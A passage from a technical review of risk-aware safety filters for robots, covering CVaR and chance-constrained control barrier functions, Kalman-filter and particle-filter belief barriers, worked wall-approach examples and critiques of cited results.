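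| Condition | k | Furthest mean position | Collision probability if Gaussian | Highest collision probability for any shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected margin ≥ 0 | 0 | 2.00 m | 50% | near 100% |
| VaR ≥ 0 (chance constraint) | 1.28 | 1.62 m | 10% | 38% |
| CVaR ≥ 0 | 1.755 | 1.47 m | 4% | 25% |
| Worst-case CVaR ≥ 0 | 3 | 1.10 m | 0.1% | 10% |

The last column allows any distribution with the same mean and variance, and follows from the one-sided Chebyshev bound, 1/(1 + k²).

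The worst-case multiplier is √((1 − δ)/δ), which equals 3 for δ = 0.1. It comes from a distribution with only two possible positions. With the mean at 1.10 m, the vehicle is at 1.00 m with probability 90% and at the wall with probability 10%. This distribution has the required standard deviation of 0.3 m, and no other with the same mean and variance has a worse tail average. A localisation system that locks onto the wrong landmark one time in ten would produce something similar.

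For a Gaussian belief, VaR and CVaR differ only in k. The CVaR limit at δ = 0.1 is equivalent to a chance constraint at 4%, and a CVaR limit at δ of about 0.25 would match the 10% chance constraint. CVaR differs from a chance constraint in more than the choice of level only when the belief is not Gaussian.

### What a quantile leaves out

Suppose the vehicle normally stops 0.5 m before the wall, but with 8% probability its wheels slip and it ends up 0.1 m beyond it. The VaR at δ = 0.1 is 0.5 m, because the slips make up less than 10% of outcomes. If a slip instead carries the vehicle 1 m beyond the wall, the VaR is still 0.5 m. The worst 10% of outcomes consists of the slips and a few normal stops, so the CVaR drops from 0.02 m to −0.7 m. A CVaR condition therefore narrowly accepts the 0.1 m overshoot and rejects the 1 m overshoot, while a chance constraint accepts both.

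The usual argument for CVaR is that it is *coherent*, a term Artzner and colleagues introduced in finance. A coherent measure has four properties. If one plan has at least as large a margin as another in every outcome, its score is at least as high (monotonicity). Moving the wall back by 10 cm raises the score by 10 cm (translation invariance), and switching from metres to centimetres multiplies it by 100 (positive homogeneity). Finally, the score of an average of two margins is at least the average of their scores. Papers that score losses instead of margins reverse this inequality and call the property convexity.

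VaR can violate the rule about averages. For example, if two independent vehicles each have an 8% chance of ending up 1 m beyond the wall and otherwise stop 0.5 m short, each has a VaR of 0.5 m. The probability that at least one fails is about 15%, so the VaR of their average margin is −0.25 m, which is worse than for either vehicle alone. The CVaR improves from −0.7 m for each vehicle alone to about −0.30 m for the average margin.

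Coherence also helps with computation. If the next margin is a linear function of the input, the inputs that satisfy a CVaR condition form a convex set. However, coherence does not ensure caution. The expected margin is also coherent, and a constraint on it permits a 50% collision probability.

CVaR depends on the size of h, so two functions that describe the same safe set can give different constraints. A chance constraint depends only on which states are safe. Singletary and colleagues tested their method on a cart with a pole, using the margin −2a_max·p − v² as h for a cart at position p moving toward a limit at p = 0 with speed v. The margin is positive as long as the cart can stop in time with deceleration a_max. A cart that crosses the limit at twice the speed has a margin four times as negative, so it counts four times as much in the tail average. This weighting is reasonable if damage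 grows with kinetic energy, but the designer has to choose h with it in mind.

### Nesting one-step risks

Ahmadi and colleagues build CVaR into a barrier condition for systems that move in discrete steps, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, w_t), where w_t is a random disturbance. They call h a *CVaR barrier function* if there is a constant r between 0 and 1 such that

CVaR_δ(h(x_{t+1})) ≥ r·h(x_t)

The margin may shrink, but its tail average after one step must be at least a fraction r of the present margin.

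Suppose the vehicle moves in one-second steps, slippage adds a Gaussian disturbance with a standard deviation of 0.1 m to each step, and r = 0.5 and δ = 0.1. At a known position of 1 m, the condition is 1 − u − 0.1755 ≥ 0.5, so the speed limit is 0.32 m/s instead of the 0.5 m/s it would be without slippage. The limit reaches zero 0.35 m from the wall, and the vehicle has to back away if it is any closer.

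Ahmadi and colleagues evaluate risk over many steps by working backwards. For each state the system could be in at step t − 1, they take the tail average of the margin over the last disturbance. This gives one number per state. That number depends on the previous disturbance, so they take the tail average again over that disturbance, and repeat this back to the start. If the barrier condition holds at every step, this nested CVaR of the margin at step t is at least r^t·h(x_0), so it is never negative.

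Nesting is stricter than a single tail average over the final outcome. If the vehicle stands still for two steps, the single CVaR is 0.25 m below the starting margin, while the nested CVaR is 0.35 m below it because it combines a bad first step with a bad second step. The gap widens with time, since the reserve grows in proportion to the number of steps with nesting and to the square root of that number without it. In return, the nested measure is *time-consistent*. If two plans are identical until some later time and one is riskier from then on, the measure cannot rank the riskier plan as safer today. This lets a controller check one step at a time.

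The case study was a simulation of Cassie, a two-legged robot. A linear pendulum model predicted the robot's horizontal motion from one footfall to the next, with step length as the input. Several hours of simulated walking yielded a bounded set of errors between this model and the full simulation. Ahmadi and colleagues sampled errors from the set, gave them equal probability and treated them as the disturbance. A predictive controller that knew nothing of a wall then walked the robot toward it:

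- Without a filter, the robot hit the wall.
- With δ = 0.999, which is practically the expected margin, the robot stopped at the wall but model errors carried it over the limit.
- With δ = 0.1, it kept its distance.

In two other scenarios, both with δ = 0.5, the robot sidestepped along an angled wall and stayed between two parallel walls while following a winding path. For the parallel walls, the filter applied CVaR to the smaller of the two margins.

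These are individual runs, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it fails. The greater caution at δ = 0.1 is consistent with the paper's lower-tail definition but not with its printed formula. The sign also affects the computation, because the printed formula leads to a difference-of-convex program, for which the solver finds only local solutions. When the lower-tail formula is used with a linear model and a linear margin, the constraint is convex and a quadratic program is enough.

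### Other risk measures and unknown distributions

Singletary and colleagues generalise the result from CVaR to any coherent, time-consistent risk measure and apply it to nonlinear dynamics. They also give a variant that steers a system back into the safe set within a finite time, as judged by the risk measure. On the simulated cart, the original controller overshot the limit. A filter on the expected margin satisfied its condition but still broke the limit frequently, while a CVaR filter with δ = 0.01 kept the cart safe for the whole run. The constraint was nonlinear in the input, but each solution took about 0.7 milliseconds on a laptop.

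Both methods require the probability of each disturbance. Kishida instead assumes a disturbance with zero mean and known covariance, and requires the barrier condition to hold for the worst-case CVaR. If flat surfaces bound the safe set, the allowance for the disturbance is a constant for each surface. The designer can compute it beforehand, and the filter remains a quadratic program. Ellipsoidal safe sets need a semidefinite program, a larger type of convex problem, which enforces a stricter condition than necessary.

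Kishida also points out that for such flat surfaces, the worst-case CVaR constraint is equivalent to a worst-case chance constraint, which requires P(h(x_{t+1}) ≥ r·h(x_t)) to be at least 1 − δ for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. VaR and CVaR therefore give the same constraint when the designer guards against all of these distributions.

In simulations of an inverted pendulum with δ = 0.3, a standard filter let the state move along the boundary of the safe set, and noise often pushed it across. The worst-case filter kept the pendulum inside all three types of safe set that Kishida tried. However, the simulated noise was Gaussian, so the tests did not include the kind of distribution that the worst-case condition is meant to handle. With the ellipsoidal set, the optimisation sometimes had no solution, so Kishida replaced it with a penalised version that has no strict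 guarantee.

### Adjusting the risk level in a crowd

Moving obstacles make it hard to choose a fixed δ. If δ is too low, the filter may find no admissible input, and if it is too high, the robot drives too close to the obstacles. The controller in *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead chooses δ at every step. It tries a list of values in ascending order, up to a cap, and uses the first for which the optimisation has a solution.

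The method also enlarges the safety distance around approaching obstacles. The margin is the squared distance to the obstacle minus R²(1 + Δ), where R is the ordinary safety distance. Δ equals 1 when the robot and obstacle head straight for each other and falls to 0 as they start to move apart. In a head-on approach, this increases the required distance by about 41%, so the robot turns earlier. Since the extra distance is only a buffer, the method raises the cap on δ by an amount that keeps the guarantee for the ordinary distance unchanged.

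In the test, a robot moved among five moving obstacles that did not try to avoid it. Their predicted positions had a standard deviation of 5 cm. Over 120 configurations, the robot reached its goal in 91.7% of runs and collided in 5.8%. With a plain distance margin and δ fixed at 0.01, it never collided but reached its goal only once, because the optimisation failed in all the other runs. With δ = 0.99, it succeeded in 57.5% of runs and collided in 10.8%. The best reinforcement learning baseline succeeded in 83.3% of runs and collided in the rest.

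Comparing versions of the method is more informative. With the enlarged distance but δ fixed at 0.01, collisions fell to 0.7% and successes to 68.1%. Adapting δ thus turned many runs without a solution into successes and some into collisions. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the robot does when the optimisation fails, but the success rate counts every such run as a failure.

The formal guarantee is weak. The cap for the ordinary distance was δ = 0.5, and for a Gaussian margin, a CVaR of exactly zero at that level corresponds to a 21% chance of violation in one 0.1-second step. The low collision rate is an empirical result, and it did not carry over to the harder simulation in the 2026 paper by Wang and colleagues, with 20 obstacles, sudden sideways moves and a robot that has to steer like a wheeled vehicle. The 2025 method succeeded in only 52.0% of those runs, slightly fewer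 than with a fixed risk level.

### When the present state is uncertain too

Most of these controllers know exactly where the machine is now and apply the risk measure only to what happens next. In the 2025 crowd paper, Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they assume perfect measurements of the current states. With only a belief about x_t, the right-hand side of the barrier condition, r·h(x_t), is random as well. The condition then becomes

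CVaR_δ(h(x_{t+1}) − r·h(x_t)) ≥ 0

and the tail average runs over the possible present states and the disturbance together.

For the vehicle with r = 0.5, the expression inside the brackets is 0.5(2 − x_t) − u − w_t. If the position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m and the slippage 0.1 m, the expression has a standard deviation of √(0.5² × 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.18 m. At a mean position of 1 m, the uncertainty in position lowers the speed limit from 0.32 to 0.18 m/s, and the limit reaches zero at a mean position of 1.37 m. Using the mean in the known-state condition would let the vehicle advance to 1.65 m, where the probability that it has already hit the wall is about 12%.

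The new condition is not sufficient alone, because part of the position error cancels in h(x_{t+1}) − r·h(x_t). If a vehicle is closer to the wall than it appears, its margin is smaller than it appears both before and after the step, and the error would cancel completely if r were 1. The controller therefore also needs CVaR_δ(h(x_t)) ≥ 0 at the start. The next margin is the sum of h(x_{t+1}) − r·h(x_t) and r·h(x_t), and because CVaR is coherent, the CVaR of this sum is at least the sum of the CVaRs. The predicted margin then has a nonnegative CVaR too, which would not follow for VaR. *Risk-Aware Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (Kishida, 2023) applies the worst-case form of this condition to the mean and covariance from a Kalman filter.

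### Choosing δ, and trusting the distribution

The δ in a CVaR condition is the share of worst outcomes to average over, and the resulting probability of a violation is usually lower than δ. Wang and colleagues and *Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) both derive the conversion for Gaussian margins, where a δ of 10% gives a violation probability of 4%. A user who can state a tolerable collision probability can use this conversion to find δ. However, that probability usually covers a whole trip, whereas δ applies to each step. By a bound in *DiffCVaR*, keeping the total risk below 10% over 100 steps requires a δ of about 0.1% per step.

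Such small values can leave the filter without a solution, as happened in the crowd tests at 1%. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Balanced Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lets a vehicle exceed its CVaR limit by a penalised amount at each step, and caps that amount using a safety analysis over several steps. In *DiffCVaR*, a policy trained by reinforcement learning sets the risk level δ and an extra safety distance for each nearby obstacle. It succeeded in 97.0% of the harder crowd runs, compared with 92.0% when only the distance was learned and 85.4% when only the risk level was learned. In that simulation at least, learning the distance mattered more than learning δ.

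A small δ also puts more weight on the part of the distribution the designer knows least about. With 100 equally likely samples, CVaR at δ = 0.01 is the worst sample. Ahmadi and colleagues used hours of simulated walking to bound the model error, but they assumed equal probabilities. In *DiffCVaR*, the simulator gave the filter the true noise parameters. A robot among real pedestrians would have to estimate them, and errors in that estimate would carry over into its CVaR.

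In the table, the collision probability at the CVaR limit of 1.47 m is 4% for a Gaussian belief, but it could be as high as 25% for a distribution with the same mean and variance and a different shape. Worst-case CVaR does not depend on the shape, but it requires the vehicle to stop 37 cm earlier. It also still needs the mean and variance to be correct. If the position estimate is 0.4 m too low, a vehicle with an estimated mean of 1.10 m has a true mean of 1.50 m, and the worst-case collision probability rises from 10% to about 26%.

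## Barrier functions over Kalman filter estimates

When the present state is uncertain, the CVaR condition needs a mean and a variance for that state at every step. A Kalman filter computes both, so its output is a natural basis for a barrier function. However, Gaussian errors have no largest value. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (2025) points out that most research on robust safe controllers assumes disturbances with known bounds, while Kalman filtering naturally leads to unbounded ones. Researchers first chose a bound that the estimation error rarely exceeds, and later applied the barrier function to the belief itself.

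### A bound that the filter rarely exceeds

Clark (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems*, extends a 2019 conference paper that introduced barrier functions for machines with random dynamics and noisy sensors. The motion follows a stochastic differential equation,

dx = (f(x) + g(x)u)dt + s dW

where W is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk, and s sets its strength. Over a time t, the noise adds a Gaussian displacement with variance s²t. The sensor also runs continuously and has Brownian noise of its own. An extended Kalman filter turns its output into an estimate x̂.

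The design starts from a distance γ such that, with probability at least 1 − ε, the estimate always stays within γ of the true state. The controller then shrinks the safe set to allow for γ and keeps the estimate inside the smaller set. For the vehicle and the wall, the new margin is 2 − γ − x̂.

The estimate also moves when the filter corrects it toward the sensor readings. At worst, this correction pushes the vehicle's estimate toward the wall at a speed of Kγ, where K is the filter's gain, so the speed limit has to allow for it:

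u ≤ 2 − γ − x̂ − Kγ

Suppose slippage adds 0.01 m² of variance per second and the sensor holds the filter's variance at 0.02 m², giving a gain of 0.5 per second. For linear systems, Clark gives γ = √(nλ/ε), where n is the number of state variables and λ is the largest variance the filter computes in any direction. With ε = 0.1, γ is 0.45 m and the vehicle has to stop when its position estimate reaches 1.33 m. A 10% chance constraint on a Gaussian belief with the same variance let the mean advance to 1.82 m.

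Chebyshev's inequality gives the formula for γ at a single instant. The paper applies it to all time, which cannot be right while noise keeps entering the system, because a Gaussian error that fluctuates forever eventually exceeds any fixed limit. *Output-Feedback Safe Control of Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems with Chance Constraints* (Zhao, Cai and Yin, 2026) uses the same kind of bound but only over a finite number of steps.

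### Why Brownian noise defeats the zeroing form

A barrier function for random dynamics can take two forms. The *reciprocal* form uses a function such as 1/h, which grows to infinity at the boundary, and the controller limits how fast it grows. The *zeroing* form uses h itself, which falls to zero at the boundary, like the barrier functions in the earlier examples. The 2019 paper covered only the reciprocal form, and the journal version added the zeroing form, with a theorem that it keeps the system safe for all time with probability 1 when the state is known.

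That theorem is false. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023), whose second author is the same Clark, refutes it with a short counterexample. The state x is a Brownian motion that no input affects, and the safe set is x ≥ 0, so h = x. The zeroing condition limits only the average rate of change of h. This average is zero, so the condition is 0 ≥ −x, which is true throughout the safe set. But Brownian motion that starts at a positive value eventually crosses zero.

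The vehicle has the same problem. Suppose it parks 1 m from the wall, its sensor is perfect, and slippage adds 0.01 m² of variance per second. Standing still satisfies the zeroing condition at every safe position, but after 100 seconds the displacement has a standard deviation of 1 m, and the vehicle has about a 32% chance of having hit the wall by then.

The original proof divided time into intervals in which h was above or below a chosen level, and argued from each interval to the next. But once Brownian motion touches a level, it crosses that level infinitely often within any length of time, however short. The sequence of intervals therefore never extends past the first touch, and the proof does not cover anything that happens later.

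The proof for the reciprocal form had the same gap, but So and colleagues found a different proof that closes it, so that guarantee stands. They also worked out what it demands of the controller. With 1/h as the reciprocal function, the condition becomes

average dh/dt ≥ q/h − h²α(h)

where q is the variance that the noise adds to h per second. With q = 0.01, the vehicle must reverse at about 0.1 m/s when it is 10 cm from the wall, at 1 m/s when it is 1 cm away, and at 10 m/s when it is 1 mm away. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) likewise finds that the inputs have to be unbounded at the safety boundary. Even that is not always enough. If the reversing speed grows only in proportion to 1/√h, the vehicle still has some chance of reaching the wall.

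Actuators have limits, so no real machine can be safe with probability 1 against this kind of noise. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes another zeroing form that gives a probability of staying in the safe set. The journal version's zeroing theorem for estimated states relies on the false zeroing theorem, so it fails too. The reciprocal version is still valid, although its error bound can hold only for a finite time.

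### Making the belief the state

Another objection, from Vahs and colleagues, is that these designs require continuous measurements, while a satellite receiver, for example, may provide none inside a building. Their belief control barrier function keeps the noise out of the barrier condition by treating the belief as the system's state.

The new state is the belief of an extended Kalman filter, which consists of a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ. For a machine with n state variables, this amounts to (n² + 3n)/2 numbers: 2 for the vehicle on a line, 14 for a wheeled robot with four state variables and 90 for a quadrotor with twelve. Between measurements these numbers evolve smoothly:

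dμ/dt = f(μ) + g(μ)u

dΣ/dt = AΣ + ΣAᵀ + Q

A is the matrix of partial derivatives of the dynamics at the current mean, and Q is the covariance that the motion noise adds per unit of time. Both equations require the model, but neither contains a random term, because the noise enters only through Q, which is known. The ordinary barrier theorem therefore applies to the belief, and the Brownian counterexample does not.

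The barrier function is the value-at-risk of the safety margin. For the wall, the probability of being on the safe side is

P(x ≤ 2) = Φ((2 − μ)/σ)

where σ is the standard deviation of the position and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. As before, a limit of 1 − δ keeps the mean k standard deviations from the wall (1.28 for δ = 0.1), so the barrier function is

h_b = 2 − μ − kσ

The paper's general definition for flat boundaries agrees with this, but two of its other formulas are printed with the wrong sign. The probability formula gives the chance of violating the constraint instead of satisfying it, and the barrier for the one-dimensional example adds kσ, which would let the mean go past the wall.

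To see what the controller enforces, let q again be the variance that slippage adds per second. For the vehicle, dμ/dt = u and the variance grows at the rate q, so σ grows at the rate q/(2σ). The condition dh_b/dt ≥ −h_b then becomes

u ≤ 2 − μ − kσ − kq/(2σ)

With a variance of 0.02 m² and q = 0.01, this condition becomes u ≤ 1.77 − μ. When the mean is at 1.82 m, where the collision probability is 10%, the vehicle has to reverse at 4.5 cm/s, just fast enough to offset the spreading of the belief. A controller that reacted only after the risk exceeded 10% would be too late.

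With this condition, the safety filter remains a quadratic program whose only unknowns are the inputs, because the Kalman filter has already computed μ and Σ. For a quadrotor whose belief has 90 numbers, the program optimises only four inputs. A predictive controller that plans in belief space is much slower because it must also optimise the beliefs at all future steps.

### The jump at each measurement

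When a measurement arrives, the belief changes instantly. For a position sensor with noise variance r, the Kalman filter computes the gain K = σ²/(σ² + r), moves the mean by K times the difference between the reading and the old mean, and multiplies the variance σ² by 1 − K. The controller does not have the reading in advance, but under the filter's model the shift of the mean is Gaussian, with an average of zero and a variance of K²(σ² + r).

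Vahs and colleagues give an example with a prior variance of 0.3, a sensor variance of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, which gives k = 2.33. The following calculation applies these values to the wall, with distances in metres.

- **Narrowing.** The gain is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75, so the variance drops to 0.075. The distance that the mean must keep from the wall falls from 1.27 m to 0.64 m, which frees 0.64 m.
- **Shifting.** The shift of the mean has a variance of 0.75² × 0.4 = 0.225, which is a standard deviation of 0.47 m.
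- **Result.** If the belief was exactly on the boundary of its safe set, it leaves the set only when the mean shifts toward the wall by more than 0.64 m, or 1.34 standard deviations. The probability of this is about 9%.

To reduce this probability to 1%, the belief must remain safe after its mean shifts 2.33 standard deviations, or 1.10 m, toward the wall. The narrowing of the belief offsets 0.64 m of this shift, and an added margin of about 0.47 m offsets the rest. The mean must therefore stay at least 1.74 m from the wall before the measurement, instead of 1.27 m.

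A measurement changes the computed collision probability without moving the vehicle. If the model is right, the probabilities after all the possible readings average out to the 1% that held before the reading. The added margin therefore serves only to make it rare for the controller to have a belief that already breaks the limit. When that happens, the barrier condition drives the belief back toward its safe set. The shortfall in h_b shrinks to at most 37% of its initial size after one second and 14% after two, provided the actuators can deliver the required input and no other bad reading arrives. Until the belief is back in the safe set, the computed risk remains above δ.

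The 1% also applies to each measurement separately, so with ten measurements per second, a belief that stayed at the edge of the tighter set would leave the original set about once every ten seconds.

### Simulated and real robots

Vahs and colleagues simulated a wheeled robot that had to reach a goal behind a round obstacle of radius 1 m. The reference controller drove the robot toward the goal without accounting for the obstacle. A sensor measured speed, heading and position ten times per second, with a standard deviation of 20 cm in position. The collision limit was 1%. Because the belief barrier needs a flat boundary, the controller replaced the circle with a straight line between the robot and the obstacle, which is stricter than the true constraint. Vahs and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting points.

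| | Stochastic barrier | Chance-constrained predictive control | Belief barrier, no added margin | Belief barrier, 1% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions in 100 runs | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Belief outside its safe set | 6.52% | 0.78% | 0.42% | 0% |
| Computing time per step | 0.8 ms | 350 ms | 0.8 ms | 1.7 ms |
| Average size of input | 1.63 | 0.67 | 1.62 | 1.52 |
| Time to reach the goal | 4.0 s | 3.4 s | 4.1 s | 4.2 s |

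The predictive controller was set to run 30 times per second but took about a third of a second per solution, so it could not have kept up on a real robot with that hardware. The collision counts are weaker evidence than the computing times, because a controller with a true collision rate of 3% would still complete 100 runs without a collision about one time in twenty.

Both baselines also had handicaps. The stochastic barrier needs continuous measurements, so the team filled the gaps between real readings with the most likely ones, and they took its error bound from the largest error in a simulation study. The predictive controller collided because the team relaxed its safety constraint when its optimisation had no solution. They write that infeasibility is not an issue for belief barriers, which is true only if the actuators can always deliver the input that the barrier condition requires.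 Because it planned ahead, the predictive controller reached the goal sooner and with less than half the control effort.

For the hardware tests, they flew a small Crazyflie quadrotor in a motion capture room. The model had six state variables, for position and velocity, and used acceleration as the input. Since acceleration affects position only through velocity, they used a second-order version of the barrier condition. In the first test, they added noise to the motion capture positions, reduced the sampling rate, and varied both along a U-shaped corridor. The standard deviation of the noise was 8 cm in the first segment, 20 cm in the second, and 15 cm in the third, which also contained an obstacle.

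With a collision limit of 5%, all 20 flights under the belief barrier avoided collisions. An ordinary barrier applied to the mean did not meet the safety specification. Under the belief barrier, the drone never took the narrow passage to the right of the obstacle. It stopped in front of the obstacle and took 5 to 10 seconds to edge around the left side. The barrier reacts only to the present belief, so the drone can get stuck in places where a planner would choose another route early on.

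The second test replaced the position measurements with an optical flow sensor, which measures only velocity. Errors in velocity add up, so the uncertainty in position grew throughout the flight. A fan blew on the drone while a person with a gamepad tried to steer it out of a box-shaped region. As the uncertainty grew, the controller kept the drone closer to the centre, and the drone's true position stayed inside the box.

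This behaviour is possible only while the position uncertainty is small enough. Suppose two opposite walls are 2 m apart and each has a 5% collision limit. The mean must then stay at least 1.645 standard deviations from both walls, which is impossible once the standard deviation exceeds 0.61 m. Beyond that, no input can satisfy both limits, and the drone needs a position measurement or somewhere to land.

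### Worst-case CVaR with a Kalman filter

The multiplier k in the belief barrier comes from the Gaussian distribution. Kishida's Kalman filter design for discrete-time linear systems uses worst-case CVaR instead, so the noise need not be Gaussian. At each step, the design applies the worst-case form of the earlier condition on h(x_{t+1}) − r·h(x_t).

For a flat boundary, this condition is linear in the input, and uncertainty lowers the limit by a multiple of that expression's standard deviation. In the earlier example with an uncertain position, the Gaussian CVaR permits a speed of 0.18 m/s at a mean position of 1 m, whereas the worst-case multiplier of 3 requires the vehicle to reverse at 0.04 m/s.

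The standard Kalman gain suits this design because it minimises the covariance of the estimation error, and a smaller covariance means a smaller reduction. For ellipsoidal safe sets, Kishida could not in general describe the permitted inputs exactly and instead derived a stricter, sufficient quadratic condition.

The claim to cover other distributions needs qualifying because, when the noise is not Gaussian, the covariance from a Kalman filter is correct on average over all the measurement sequences that could have occurred. It may not describe the uncertainty that remains after the measurements the controller actually received. The condition also applies to the predicted belief before the next measurement arrives. A bad measurement can then shift the mean enough to break the limit, as in the analysis by Vahs and colleagues, and this design adds no margin for that.

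The simulated vehicle had position and velocity as its state, acceleration as its input and a position sensor with a standard deviation of 30 cm. It started 7 m from its target and had to approach without exceeding a speed limit that fell as it got closer. The vehicle stayed in the safe set with δ = 0.3, but most of its trajectory was in the unsafe region under a controller that used the expected margin instead.

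Zhao and colleagues later repeated the example 100 times, with a sensor that measured velocity instead of position. The vehicle stayed safe throughout 76 runs with the worst-case CVaR controller, 5 with a plain barrier on the estimate, and none without a safety filter. They note that the design has no theoretical bound on the probability of a safe run.

Their alternative places a condition on the expected margin of the estimate and uses it to derive a bound for a finite run. They tuned the new method to match the older method's safety rate at several levels. With an ellipsoidal safe set, it took 45 to 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 2.7 to 5 seconds for the older method. With a flat boundary, it was slower, at 11 to 15 milliseconds compared with 7 to 10. The theorem behind the bound does not cover the flat-boundary comparison, because it requires the margin h to have a maximum and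 the margin for a flat boundary has none.

### Risk at an instant and risk over a run

The limit in a belief barrier, like the δ in the CVaR filters, applies at each moment rather than to a whole run. Suppose a robot spends a long time exactly at a limit of 1%. If its position error stays the same throughout, as it might for a parked robot with no new measurements, the probability of a violation during the whole period is also 1%. If the error takes 100 independent values, the probability is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The barrier condition does not distinguish between these cases. In Kishida's simulation a run had 80 steps, and a 30% limit at each step does not imply any useful limit on the whole run.

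For finite systems and particle beliefs, other methods bound the risk of a whole mission.

### When the computed belief is wrong

The risk limit also applies to the belief the filter computes, which is only an approximation for nonlinear systems. Vahs and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and leave it to future work.

The mismatch can be large. Suppose the earlier sensor, which measures only the distance to a post at x = 1, returns a reading of 0.5 m when the filter's mean is at 0.9 m. The extended Kalman filter linearizes the measurement model at that mean, which treats the vehicle as left of the post, so the update moves the mean toward 0.5 m and reduces the variance. If the vehicle is actually at 1.5 m, the mean is now further from the true position, and the belief barrier permits a higher speed toward the wall.

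An error in the sensor's noise model can do similar damage. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) simulates a sensor whose error grows with the quantity it measures, as in some camera-based systems. It compares a standard extended Kalman filter, which assumes a fixed noise level, with a version that models the growing error. Each filter supplies the belief for a barrier defined as the CVaR of the margin at a risk level of 0.1%. The paper describes this barrier as equivalent to the chance constraint, but it is stricter.

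In the first test, a vehicle moving along a line headed for a target at 6 m but had to stay below 5 m. The sensor read about 10% too high, and measurements arrived only every ten seconds. With the standard filter, the vehicle's true position never exceeded 4.64 m, while its estimated position reached 5.00 m. With the corrected filter, both reached 4.96 m. The standard filter's error was on the safe side in this test because it made the 5 m limit appear closer. A sensor that read 10% too low would have made the limit appear farther away, which could have led the vehicle to cross it.

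The second test had a wheeled robot follow a winding path between two limits. With the standard filter, about 14% of the runs failed because of large estimation errors, and the robot never returned to its safe set. None failed with the corrected filter. The standard filter's computed uncertainty (the sum of its variances) averaged 0.13, compared with 0.30 for the corrected filter. The standard filter therefore computed less uncertainty despite being less accurate, and the belief barrier could not detect this because the covariance is its only measure of uncertainty. The corrected filter had the advantage of using the simulated sensor's true noise parameters, which would have to be estimated on a real robot.

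## Particle filter beliefs and guarantees for a whole mission

The Gaussian belief barrier keeps the mean position a fixed number of standard deviations from the wall, which works when a single bell curve describes where the vehicle might be. A particle filter can represent a belief of any shape. Barriers built on its particles can also limit the risk over a period of time instead of only at each instant.

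### When a Gaussian covers two places

In the earlier example with the post, the sensor reading meant that the vehicle was near either x = 0.5 m or x = 1.5 m. Suppose the vehicle's route makes the first position four times as likely as the second. The belief then has two peaks, with 80% of the probability around 0.5 m and 20% around 1.5 m. If each peak has a standard deviation of 5 cm, the whole belief has a mean of 0.7 m and a standard deviation of 0.40 m.

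The vehicle now drives toward the wall at x = 2 m without new measurements, so both peaks move forward by the same distance. A Gaussian with the same mean and standard deviation satisfies a 10% collision limit until the mean reaches 1.48 m. By then the smaller peak is at 2.28 m, so the true collision probability is 20%. The vehicle should have stopped when the mean reached 1.2 m, where half of the smaller peak is past the wall.

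A Gaussian approximation can also be too conservative. If the two peaks are equally likely, it stops the mean at 1.36 m, where the collision probability is only about 0.1%.

A particle filter might represent the uneven belief with 800 particles in one clump and 200 in the other. The controller can then check the 10% limit by counting the particles past the wall. At most 100 of the 1,000 may be there.

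### A barrier function on a cloud of particles

*Risk-aware Control for Robots with Non-Gaussian Belief Spaces* (Vahs and Tumova, 2023) builds a barrier function on the particles. It stacks all the particles' states into one vector, which has 3,000 entries for 1,000 particles with three state variables each. Between measurements, every particle follows the known dynamics with the same control input but its own random noise. The safety filter is still a quadratic program over the input alone, and it took about a millisecond to solve with 5,000 particles.

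Unlike the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, the particles move randomly between measurements. The barrier therefore uses the reciprocal form, 1/h.

The safety margin of the belief is its CVaR. The average over the worst particles only approximates it, and a small sample can easily miss the worst outcomes. Vahs and Tumova therefore use a lower bound on the CVaR that fails with probability at most β if the particles are independent samples. With N particles, the bound assigns a probability of √(ln(1/β)/(2N)) to the worst possible margin. For β = 5%, this probability is 3.9% with 1,000 particles and 12% with 100. For δ = 20% and 1,000 particles, the bound averages over the worst 16.1% of the particles and the 3.9% assigned to the worst possible margin.

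The theorem requires a worst possible margin. A round obstacle has one, because nothing can be further inside it than its centre. A Gaussian belief about the distance to a flat wall has no worst value, so the theorem does not strictly cover the first test, a simulated drone flying toward a wall. In that test, a Kalman filter supplied the exact CVaR for comparison. The plain particle average overestimated it in every case with 100 particles and in 69.5% of cases with 1,000. The lower bound never overestimated it, but was too low by an average of 0.18 with 100 particles and 0.025 with 1,000.

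The second test started with a two-peaked belief. A wheeled robot had to pass a round danger zone, using noisy distance readings from an antenna once per second. Vahs and Tumova ran each controller 100 times:

| Quantity the barrier uses | Collisions | Average margin |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the particles | 46 | 0.85 |
| Most likely particle | 42 | 0.80 |
| Ball around the mean, from Chebyshev's inequality | 0 | 2.45 |
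| CVaR of the particles, δ = 0.2 | 2 | 0.95 |
| CVaR of the particles, δ = 0.05 | 0 | 1.71 |

The first two barriers ignore the spread of the belief, so their failures are weak evidence about Gaussian beliefs. The Chebyshev ball, which uses the mean and covariance, was safe but kept the robot much further away. None of the baselines was a Gaussian belief barrier, so the test does not measure how much the particles improve on one.

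Vahs and Tumova also ran the filter on a mobile robot with laser scanners, using between 3,000 and 4,000 particles at 30 updates per second. When they cut off the laser data, the particles spread out and the filter steered the robot further from the forbidden area. They had no independent measurement of the robot's position, so its true distance from that area is unknown.

### Uncertainty about a moving obstacle

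Often the robot's own position is known reasonably well, but something else is uncertain. *Risk-Aware Robot Control in Dynamic Environments Using Belief Control Barrier Functions* (Han, Vahs and Tumova, 2025) applies the same idea to a moving object, using samples to represent the object's possible positions.

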